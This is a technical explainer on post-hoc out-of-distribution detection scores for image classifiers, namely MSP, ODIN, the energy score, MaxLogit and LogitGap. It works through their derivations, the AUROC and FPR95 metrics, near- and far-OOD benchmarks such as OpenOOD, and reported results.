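# Post-hoc out-of-distribution scores (ODIN, energy, DICE) and how training changes them

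## What the detectors must do and how they are measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. Most of the research is about image classifiers. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will eventually receive a picture of an eleventh, and it can only assign that picture to one of the ten. An input drawn from the same distribution and classes as the training data is in-distribution (ID). Anything else is out-of-distribution (OOD), which in most benchmarks means an image whose true class is not among the training classes.

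Many detectors leave the trained network unchanged and use it to compute a single number for each input, called a post-hoc score. ODIN, the energy score and DICE are well-known examples. They use different quantities inside the same network, so a training method that improves detection with one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Why an unknown object gets a confident label

A classifier ends in a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs. Training strengthens whatever features separate cats from dogs, but doesn't favour features that would separate either from an airplane. If an airplane shares some of the features the network uses to recognise dogs, the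 network labels it "dog", possibly with high confidence.

The softmax also exaggerates small differences because it exponentiates the raw outputs. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the raw outputs gives the class with the larger output a probability of 99.3%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%.

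A network's confidence doesn't reliably fall with distance from the training data either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays within one region. There the gaps between the outputs grow in proportion to the factor, so for almost every input the top probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixels have a fixed range and a photograph can't be scaled without limit.

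According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a detector must decide whether an input's true class is a known one and, if it is, still name that class correctly. A system that rejected everything would catch every unknown object but be useless. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) separates semantic shift, where the classes change, from covariate shift, where only the appearance changes, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. A score that drops for every odd-looking image will reject inputs that the classifier could have handled.

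### The quantities a score can use

An image $x$ passes through many layers and comes out as a list of numbers $z$, the penultimate activations. In ResNet-50, a common network for the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, $z$ has 2,048 entries. The last layer holds a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class and a constant $b_k$ for each class. It computes the logits, the raw outputs:

$$f_k = \sum_i W_{ki} z_i + b_k$$

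The softmax then gives class $k$ the probability $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$.

Each step can lose information. Some changes in $z$ cancel out when multiplied by $W$ and leave every logit unchanged. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of all scores computed from logits, which cannot detect an OOD image whose logits look like those of a known class, however unusual the rest of $z$ may be. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 97.6%, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −3.

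Detectors differ mainly in where along this chain they take their numbers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) sorts 21 post-hoc methods this way. Seven, including ODIN and energy, work mainly from the logits or the softmax, though ODIN also makes a small change to the input. Four use the penultimate activations, for instance by measuring distances to stored training examples. Seven combine activations and outputs, including DICE, which drops some of the last-layer weights. Of the remaining three, two use earlier layers and one uses gradients.

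### Post-hoc scores, thresholds and the MSP baseline

Formally, a post-hoc score is a function $S(x)$ computed from a finished classifier. The detector compares it with a threshold $\lambda$: it accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Papers differ on the sign, but here a higher score always means "more likely ID". Setting $\lambda$ takes no OOD examples. One computes the score on held-out ID images and picks the value that, say, 95% of them reach. (Some scores have further parameters, and tuning those is a harder matter.)

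The alternative is to change the training itself, with a different loss, an added branch in the network, or a set of outlier images on which the network is trained to make low-confidence predictions. This requires a training run and may reduce accuracy on the known classes. Post-hoc scores avoid both problems, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) add in *OpenOOD* that they are compatible with models trained under different losses. They are compatible in the sense that one can always compute the score, but only a test can show whether it still separates ID from OOD after a change of loss.

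The baseline score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the network gives its predicted class. It needs no extra data and no extra pass through the network. MSP can separate digits from random noise even though the digit classifier gave noise a score of 91%, because detection depends on the order of the scores and not on their level. The classifier scored a real digit above a noise image about 90% of the time.

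MSP works poorly when OOD inputs also score close to 1. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image gets an MSP of 1.0, and a house number from the SVHN dataset gets 0.99. MSP orders this pair correctly, but a threshold above 0.99 would also reject many ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so in practice the detector accepts the house number. The logits of the two images differ much more clearly, which motivates the energy score.

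Li and colleagues trace the problem to MSP measuring doubt about *which* known label is right. An ImageNet photograph containing two known objects can split the probability between them and score low, although it is plainly ID. When Li and colleagues compared only such multi-label images with OOD images, logit-based scores ranked the ID image higher in only about 60% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that no score of this kind can be a principled test for unknown classes. They seem right that such scores offer no guarantee, but measurements are needed to show how often a score works on a given model and dataset.

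### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Its estimate is the share of all ID-OOD test pairs in which the ID input scores higher, with ties counting one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better.

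The example below uses ten invented scores to show how the two diverge. Both detectors produce the same ten values but assign them to different inputs.

| | Scores of 5 ID inputs | Scores of 5 OOD inputs | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.51, 0.42 | 80% | 100% |
| Detector B | 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.80, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.65, 0.51, 0.42, 0.35 | 80% | 20% |

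The five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. With detector A, four ID inputs score higher than all five OOD inputs and the fifth scores higher than none, so 20 of the 25 pairs are ranked correctly. With detector B, each ID input scores higher than four OOD inputs, which also gives 20 of 25. FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of the ID inputs, which here means all five. Detector A then needs a threshold of 0.35, and every OOD input passes. Detector B needs 0.72, and only the OOD input at 0.99 passes. Detector A's one low-scoring ID input therefore raises its FPR95 to 100%, but it lowers AUROC by the same amount as detector B's one high-scoring OOD input.

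AUROC and FPR95 can also rank real detectors differently. With SVHN as the OOD set, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.89% for MSP and 90.96% for energy, which slightly favors MSP. But FPR95 was 48.49% for MSP and 35.59% for energy, so energy accepted far fewer of the house-number images as in-distribution.

FPR95 values aren't always comparable across papers, because papers differ in which inputs they count as positive. Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive. AUROC stays the same under this switch, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, the two detectors would swap places, with detector A at 20% and detector B at 100%.

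This affects real comparisons. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports MSP and energy for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes. This time MSP does better, with an AUROC of 87.19% against 86.36% for energy and an FPR95 of 53.08% against 66.60%. The average AUROCs match those of Zhang and colleagues, so the FPR95 figures presumably follow their convention too. The result doesn't contradict the one from Liu and colleagues, who used a different network, a different OOD set and quite possibly a different definition of FPR95.

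FPR95 is also noisier than AUROC. Over three training runs of the same network, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that MSP's standard deviation on CIFAR-100 is 0.40 points in AUROC and 6.02 points in FPR95. A gain of three or four points in FPR95 from a single run is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 50%. It flags 50 of the OOD inputs along with 495 ID ones, so about one in eleven flagged inputs is OOD. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue more generally that evaluations pay too little attention to the threshold, and propose a metric that penalises poor separation between ID and OOD scores. AUROC and FPR95 nevertheless remain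 the standard metrics.

### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the OpenOOD benchmark

A detector can do well on one OOD set and badly on another, and for years authors chose their own sets. OpenOOD, a shared codebase with fixed datasets, data splits and metrics, is the main attempt to standardize the tests. Yang and colleagues released it in 2022 with over 30 methods, and version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40. For the smaller datasets, version 1.5 trains a ResNet-18 three times per method and averages the results. For full ImageNet, it applies the post-hoc scores to publicly available models. The OOD images it sets aside for tuning come from classes that do not appear in the test sets.

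OpenOOD divides the OOD sets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which clearly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near: both datasets come from the same larger collection of small photographs, so little besides the classes changes. SVHN is far, since house numbers differ from animals and vehicles in content and in low-level appearance. MSP reaches an AUROC of 87.19% on the first and 91.46% on the second in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The averages over each group, from Zhang and colleagues, look like this:

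| Training data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | MSP AUROC, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.03 / 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.27 / 77.76 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.02 / 85.23 |

The middle row shows that MSP does worse on the far sets than on the near sets for the CIFAR-100 classifier, so "far" describes the images and doesn't guarantee that they are easy to detect. Near-OOD detection can still be very hard. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD set. The activations for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and a score based on distances between activations got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

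ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say what counts as near. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so the lower near-OOD average in the last row is partly a result of the grouping. The iNaturalist set, which consists of photographs of plant species, is far-OOD, and NINCO is near-OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built NINCO from 5,879 images in 64 classes, after checking each image by hand for ImageNet objects. They also inspected 400 random images from each of the older test sets and found ImageNet classes in 2.5% of the iNaturalist images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 41.6% of the SSB-hard images.

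Errors on that scale limit the AUROC a detector can reach. If the mislabelled images in SSB-hard score like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector would reach only about 79% there, and SSB-hard makes up half of the near-OOD average for ImageNet. Contamination can also make a good network look bad. Li and colleagues cite the "striped" images in Textures as a case where logit-based scores do no better than chance. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the stripes in this category often belong to a zebra, an ImageNet class, so at least some of the network's confident predictions may have been correct.

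## Computing a score from the logits: ODIN and energy

ODIN and the energy score both use a trained classifier's logits. ODIN, like MSP, depends on how far the top logit is above the others, whereas the energy score depends mainly on the top logit's value, so it changes when all the logits rise or fall together.

### ODIN step by step

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN as an improvement on MSP. It has two parameters, a temperature $T$ and a step size $\varepsilon$. To score an image $x$:

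1. Run $x$ through the network, divide the logits by $T$ and apply the softmax, which gives each class $k$ the probability
$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$
Call the class with the highest probability $\hat y$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels of the image.
3. Move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:
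$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$
4. Run the altered image $\tilde x$ through the network and take its highest probability, again at temperature $T$, as the score.
5. Accept the image as ID if the score is above the threshold.

With $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, ODIN is the same as MSP. The third step reverses a well-known adversarial attack that shifts pixels slightly to lower the probability of the true class. ODIN shifts them to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it needs no label.

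For most OOD sets, the best settings for a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 were $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this $\varepsilon$ is about a third of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Liang, Li and Srikant tuned both parameters on held-out OOD images, but a later variant, Generalized ODIN, doesn't need OOD images for tuning. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image, while MSP needs one forward pass. The predicted label still comes from the original image, so accuracy on the known classes doesn't change.

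### Why a high temperature changes the ranking

Dividing the logits by $T$ never changes which class comes top for an image. It can change which of two images gets the higher score. Write $\Delta_i = f_{\hat y} - f_i$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{\hat y}/T}$ gives

$$\frac{1}{S_{\hat y}} = 1 + \sum_{i \ne \hat y} e^{-\Delta_i/T}$$

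At $T=1$, a class with a gap of 2 adds 0.135 to this sum, and a class with a gap of 12 adds 0.000006. MSP therefore depends almost entirely on the classes whose logits are closest to that of the predicted class. This is a disadvantage when some of the known classes look alike. For example, Liang, Li and Srikant show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog whose "cat" logit is close to its "dog" logit, while its vehicle logits are far lower.

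As an invented example, suppose a ten-class network gives a dog photograph a logit of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and −2 for every other class, and gives an unknown object 6 for one class and 1 for each of the others. MSP is 88% for the dog and 94% for the unknown object, so the unknown object wrongly scores higher. The average gap between the top logit and the others ranks them correctly, at 10.9 for the dog and 5 for the unknown object.

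A high temperature moves the score from the closest rivals towards the average gap. When the gaps are small compared with $T$, a second-order Taylor expansion of each exponential gives, for $K$ classes,

$$\frac{1}{S_{\hat y}} \approx K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right), \qquad U_1 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq\hat y}\Delta_i, \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq\hat y}\Delta_i^2$$

$U_1$ is the mean gap and $U_2$ is the mean squared gap, which equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps. The score rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$.

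On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ID images tended to have the larger $U_1$, which helps detection. But among images with the same $U_1$, ID images also had the larger $U_2$, meaning their gaps were more uneven. Liang, Li and Srikant attribute this to classes that share features, like dogs and cats. The $U_2$ term therefore lowers the scores of ID images relative to OOD ones, and a high temperature shrinks it. At $T=1000$, $U_2$ is divided by 2,000. The expansion doesn't strictly apply at $T=1$, where the gaps are much larger than the temperature, but the exact formula leads to a similar conclusion there, since a single class with a logit close to the largest can lower an ID image's score.

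The limit can be worked out exactly. As $T$ grows,

$$T\left(K - \frac{1}{S_{\hat y}}\right) \longrightarrow \sum_i (f_{\hat y} - f_i) = (K-1)\,U_1 = K\,(f_{\hat y} - \bar f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of all $K$ logits. For a fixed $T$, the left-hand side rises whenever $S_{\hat y}$ rises, so both put images in the same order. Without the input step, then, ODIN at a high temperature ranks images by their top logit minus their mean logit.

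At large $T$, the scores are all just above $1/K$. With ten classes and $T=1000$, a mean gap of 10 gives a score of about 0.1009 and a mean gap of 5 gives about 0.1005. This doesn't affect detection, which uses only the order of the scores, but it does mean that raising $T$ further achieves nothing. In the experiments the benefit levelled off above about $T=100$, and Liang, Li and Srikant prove that the detection error tends to a constant as $T$ grows.

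### What the input step adds

For a small step, the change in the log of the top probability is

$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big\|_1$$

The last term is the step size times the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixels, because each pixel moves in the direction that raises the score. The same step raises the score more for an image with a larger gradient.

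Liang, Li and Srikant measured these gradients and found that they tend to be larger for ID images than for most OOD images, even when the images have the same softmax score. An ID image and an OOD image with equal scores before the step can therefore have different scores after it. They observed this on particular networks and datasets, and nobody has shown that it must hold elsewhere. A step that is too large makes detection worse, probably because the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

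At high temperature, $\log S_{\hat y}$ is nearly a constant plus a multiple of $U_1/T$, and its gradient is the same multiple of $\nabla U_1/T$. The temperature therefore cancels when the two parts are combined, and to first order ODIN ranks images by $U_1(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x U_1(x)\|_1$.

### ODIN's original results

The best-known result from 2017 is for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set. FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. The same network design did much less well on other pairs of datasets:

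| Training data | OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 | 83.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2 | 44.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
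| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 |

The last row is the hardest test because the two sets of images differ only in their classes. ODIN barely improves on MSP there because its best setting was $T=1$ with a step of only 0.0002, which is almost the same as MSP. Liang, Li and Srikant illustrate the difficulty with an apple (a training class) and a red pepper (not one). The network produces nearly the same logits for both, so no formula applied to the logits can separate them reliably.

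Cropping also made the best-known test easier. A crop shows a small patch of a scene, while a resized image shows the whole scene. By a standard measure of statistical distance, the cropped Tiny ImageNet images lie 0.41 from CIFAR-100 and the resized ones only 0.088. The 80 and 20 classes in the last row are 0.057 apart. ODIN's gain also depended on the architecture. On a Wide ResNet, again trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the cropped images, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 38.9% to 23.4%, a far smaller drop than on the DenseNet.

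### From the softmax denominator to the energy score

The energy score takes its name from physics, where a system at temperature $T$ is in a state of energy $E$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. The softmax has the same form if the energy of assigning label $y$ to input $x$ is minus the logit, $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$. In physics, the log of the sum in the denominator gives the free energy of the whole system. Liu and colleagues define the energy of an input in the same way, as $E(x) = -T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$. ID inputs should have low energy, so the score is the negative:

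$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

It takes one forward pass and, with $T$ fixed at 1, has nothing to tune.

Taking the log of MSP at $T=1$ shows how the two scores are related:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = f_{\max} + E(x) = f_{\max} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

Liu and colleagues observe that ID inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score. The log of MSP is the top logit minus the energy score, so much of the useful difference cancels. MSP barely separates the CIFAR-10 photograph from the house number (1.0 against 0.99), but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

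Rearranging the identity gives $S_{\text{energy}} = f_{\max} + \log(1/\mathrm{MSP})$. The second term is small for a confident prediction, so the energy score is close to the top logit. The term is about 0.01 for the house number, and nearly all of the difference in energy between the two images comes from their top logits. It always lies between 0 and $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) derives the same split and shows that the second term shrinks as the logits are scaled up.

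Surprisingly, the correction grows when MSP falls, so if two inputs have the same top logit, the one whose other logits are closer to it gets the higher energy score. This can help when an ID image resembles several known classes, such as similar breeds of dog, since high logits for all of them suggest a familiar kind of object. It hurts when an unknown object moderately activates many unrelated classes.

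Temperature also affects the energy score differently than it affects ODIN. For large $T$, the energy score approaches $T\log K + \bar f$. The first term is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on the mean logit $\bar f$, which gives the top logit no extra weight. Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 got worse as they raised $T$ from 1 to 1,000, and recommend $T=1$.

Some classes may also have higher logits than others on every image. *TriScore* (2026) estimates each class's average logit on ID data and subtracts it before computing the energy, so that these offsets don't affect the score.

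### The maximum logit

If the top logit largely determines the score, one can use it alone. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed this score, usually called MaxLogit, for classifiers with hundreds of classes. ImageNet has many classes that look alike. A classifier may split its probability among several of them for an ordinary ID photograph, and MSP then flags the photograph because its exact class is unclear. Logits don't have to sum to a fixed total, so the top logit can stay high even when similar classes also have high logits.

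For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures, from 79% to 83% on Places365 and from 75% to 77% on LSUN, a set of scenes. On CIFAR-10, the average rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%, which fits the explanation because its ten classes are fairly distinct.

MaxLogit's largest average gain over MSP was for a network trained on Places365 scenes, where AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from the training data, MaxLogit's AUROC was 64%, compared with 61% for MSP, but its FPR95 was one point worse.

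MaxLogit also works for images with several correct labels. Training on such images treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so the network has no softmax. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to the logits of a network trained on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with many objects, AUROC dropped by 19.6 points.

### An example with three logits

The following two invented inputs to a three-class network show how the scores can disagree.

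| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 2, 1 | 5, −4, −4 |
| MSP | 0.9995 | 0.9998 |
| Mean gap $U_1$ | 8.5 | 9 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 |
| Energy score, $T=1$ | 10.0005 | 5.0002 |

MSP and the mean gap put B slightly ahead of A, as would ODIN at a high temperature without its input step. MaxLogit and energy put A far ahead.

The scores disagree only because A's logits have a higher mean (4.33) than B's (−1). Subtracting 5.33 from each of A's logits gives 4.67, −3.33 and −4.33, whose mean is also −1. This leaves MSP and $U_1$ unchanged but lowers A's energy score to 4.67, so B is now ahead on every score.

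We can't tell from the numbers which input is OOD. Energy is the better score if the overall level of the logits depends on how familiar the input is, and the mean gap is better if that level is noise.

### Does the energy score measure density?

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument that the level does carry information. They describe the energy score as "provably aligned" with the input density, meaning that inputs with a higher score are more likely under the training distribution. If this were true of ordinary classifiers, the energy score would be close to an ideal detector.

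The idea comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They use the logits to define a joint probability of inputs and labels, $p(x,y) = e^{f_y(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is an unknown constant that makes the total 1. Summing over the labels gives

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \log Z$$

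$Z$ is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by this $p(x)$. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ gives the usual softmax.

The algebra shows only that the logits define *some* density. Whether that density resembles the density of the training data depends on the training, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, doesn't constrain the density. Cross-entropy is minus the log of the softmax probability of the true class. Adding the same number $c(x)$ to all the logits of an input leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but it changes the energy score by $c(x)$, which can be any function of the input.

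Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of the last-layer weights $W$ makes such a change to a finished network. Each logit then increases by $v \cdot z$, where $z$ is the vector of penultimate activations. The network's predictions, probabilities, MSP scores and ODIN scores stay the same, but the order of its energy scores can change. In the most extreme case, one subtracts the input's energy score from each logit. The logits are then the log-probabilities of the classes, and the energy score is 0 for every input, so it can't detect out-of-distribution inputs even though the network classifies as accurately as before.

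Grathwohl and colleagues explicitly note this freedom and use it in their method. They add a term to the ordinary classifier's training objective that raises $\log p(x)$ on real images relative to images sampled from the model.

Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training should raise the energy score of training images, because cross-entropy pushes the logit of the true class up and the others down. This is usually true. If the logits could move freely, a small training step would change the energy score in proportion to $p_y(1-p_y) - \sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, and this is positive whenever $p_y$ is above one half. But the argument covers only training images, so it gives no reason to expect low energy scores on other inputs. Energy fine-tuning is meant to keep those scores low by training on outliers as well.

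*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives a counterexample in which the true density is known. The data come from several bell-shaped clusters of the same shape and size, one per class. The log density of cluster $i$ at $x$ contains a term that depends on $x$ but not on $i$. A linear classifier can leave that term out and still give the exact class probabilities, because the term cancels in the softmax, but leaving it out changes the energy.

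In one dimension, with clusters of variance 1 centred at 2 and −2, the classifier's logits are $2x-2$ and $-2x-2$. At $x=2$, the centre of a cluster, the energy score is 2. At $x=10$, far from all the data, it is 18, although the true density is about 80 trillion times lower. MSP and the mean gap also score $x=10$ as more in-distribution than $x=2$. Hein and colleagues proved this failure for ReLU networks in general, and replacing MSP with energy doesn't remove it.

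Morteza and Li then correct the score by replacing each logit with minus half the squared distance to the centre of its class, scaled by the spread of the data. In their idealised setting, this recovers the density. On real networks, they used distances between penultimate activations, and average FPR95 fell from 73.60% to 57.03% for a CIFAR-100 network but rose from 33.01% to 37.21% for a CIFAR-10 one.

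Density may not be the right target. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, a model trained purely to estimate density, had an AUROC of 5% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, which means it nearly always rated SVHN images as more likely. Their own model did better, with 67% using its density and 89% using its MSP. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's energy score reached 91%. Density estimation seems unlikely to explain that result, since a model trained to estimate density did much worse.

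A more modest explanation is that training leaves the overall level of the logits nearly fixed. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits sums to zero over the classes. If the last layer is trained from scratch with plain gradient descent, the updates to the rows of $W$ therefore also sum to zero, and the average row stays at its small starting value or shrinks with weight decay (a routine penalty on large weights). The mean logit should then stay small for most inputs. In such a network, the top logit, the energy score and the top logit's gap above the mean are all close for confident predictions, so energy works for much the same reason as ODIN. Other training methods may let the mean logit vary.

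### Energy's original results

Liu and colleagues tested the score on Wide ResNets without any retraining. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC averaged over six OOD sets.

| Training data | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.04 / 90.90 | 35.71 / 91.09 | 33.01 / 91.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.41 / 75.53 | 74.64 / 77.43 | 73.60 / 79.56 |
| SVHN | 22.52 / 96.33 | not reported | 13.83 / 97.18 |

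For the CIFAR-10 network, energy lowered FPR95 by 18 points but raised AUROC by only one, so most of its benefit was near the threshold and the overall ranking hardly improved. The gain also varied a lot between OOD sets. On LSUN crops, FPR95 fell from 30.80% to 8.26%. On Textures, it fell from 59.28% to 52.79%, while AUROC dropped from 88.50% to 85.22%. With the CIFAR-100 network and SVHN as the OOD set, energy's FPR95 was slightly worse than MSP's (85.82% against 84.59%).

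Energy did slightly better than ODIN on average, and it requires no gradient computation or parameter tuning. For the CIFAR-10 network, ODIN had the lower FPR95 on four of the six sets, by between one and four points, but its FPR95 on Places365 was much higher than energy's (57.40% against 40.14%). None of the six sets is near-OOD, so these averages give little idea of how energy handles unfamiliar classes that look like the training data.

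### LogitGap and a direct test of the mean gap

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposed LogitGap, which uses the mean gap between the top logit and the rest as a score in its own right. Its basic formula is exactly $U_1$, so it ranks inputs in the order that ODIN without its input step approaches at high temperatures.

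The version they recommend averages over only the $N$ largest logits:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}(f_{(1)} - f_{(j)})$$

where $f_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest logit. The reason for stopping at $N$ is that the lowest logits belong to classes with no resemblance to the image, and they look much the same for ID and OOD inputs. By default $N$ is 20% of the classes when there are many of them, so 200 for ImageNet. It can also be set with artificial outliers made by mixing the features of 100 ID images, which gives 88 for ImageNet.

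Liang, Hou and colleagues compared LogitGap with other scores on ordinary classifiers and on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP can classify without further training by measuring the similarity between an image and the name of each class, and these similarities serve as logits. The table shows average AUROC, using the default $N$ for CLIP.

| Model and ID data | OOD sets | MSP | ODIN | MaxLogit | Energy | LogitGap |
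|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | six near and far sets | 89.83 | 86.26 | 89.90 | 90.00 | 90.62 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | five near and far sets | 84.62 | 83.58 | 84.33 | 84.03 | 84.65 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | NINCO, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD | 77.15 | – | 76.96 | 74.80 | 79.23 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 90.74 | – | 83.75 | 79.69 | 90.76 |

On the two ordinary classifiers, LogitGap beats energy by about 0.6 points, and on ImageNet it is level with MSP. Within the ImageNet average, LogitGap is better than energy on NINCO (82.25% against 79.70%) but worse on Textures (87.15% against 88.70%). ODIN comes last in both rows, so its large gains from 2017 don't extend to these networks and test sets. MaxLogit doesn't beat MSP on ImageNet here either, although earlier results favoured it.

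On CLIP the differences are much larger, and energy falls 4 to 11 points behind LogitGap. The overall level of the logits seems to be the cause. ImageNet photographs have an average top logit of 30.8, and their other logits average 17.3. For Textures the figures are 28.7 and 18.9. The overall level is higher for the texture images, which hides part of the difference in the top logit. The top logits differ by 2.1, while the gaps between the top logit and the average of the others differ by 3.7. On Textures alone, energy gets an AUROC of 66.08% and LogitGap 85.73%.

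By contrast, the mean logit of the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 hardly changes between datasets, so subtracting it gains little. It is about 0.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 1.3 for SVHN, while the top logit averages 9.0 and 5.5. This fits the argument that cross-entropy training keeps the mean logit nearly fixed. The cancellation between rows of $W$ doesn't apply to CLIP, because CLIP gets its class vectors from a text encoder.

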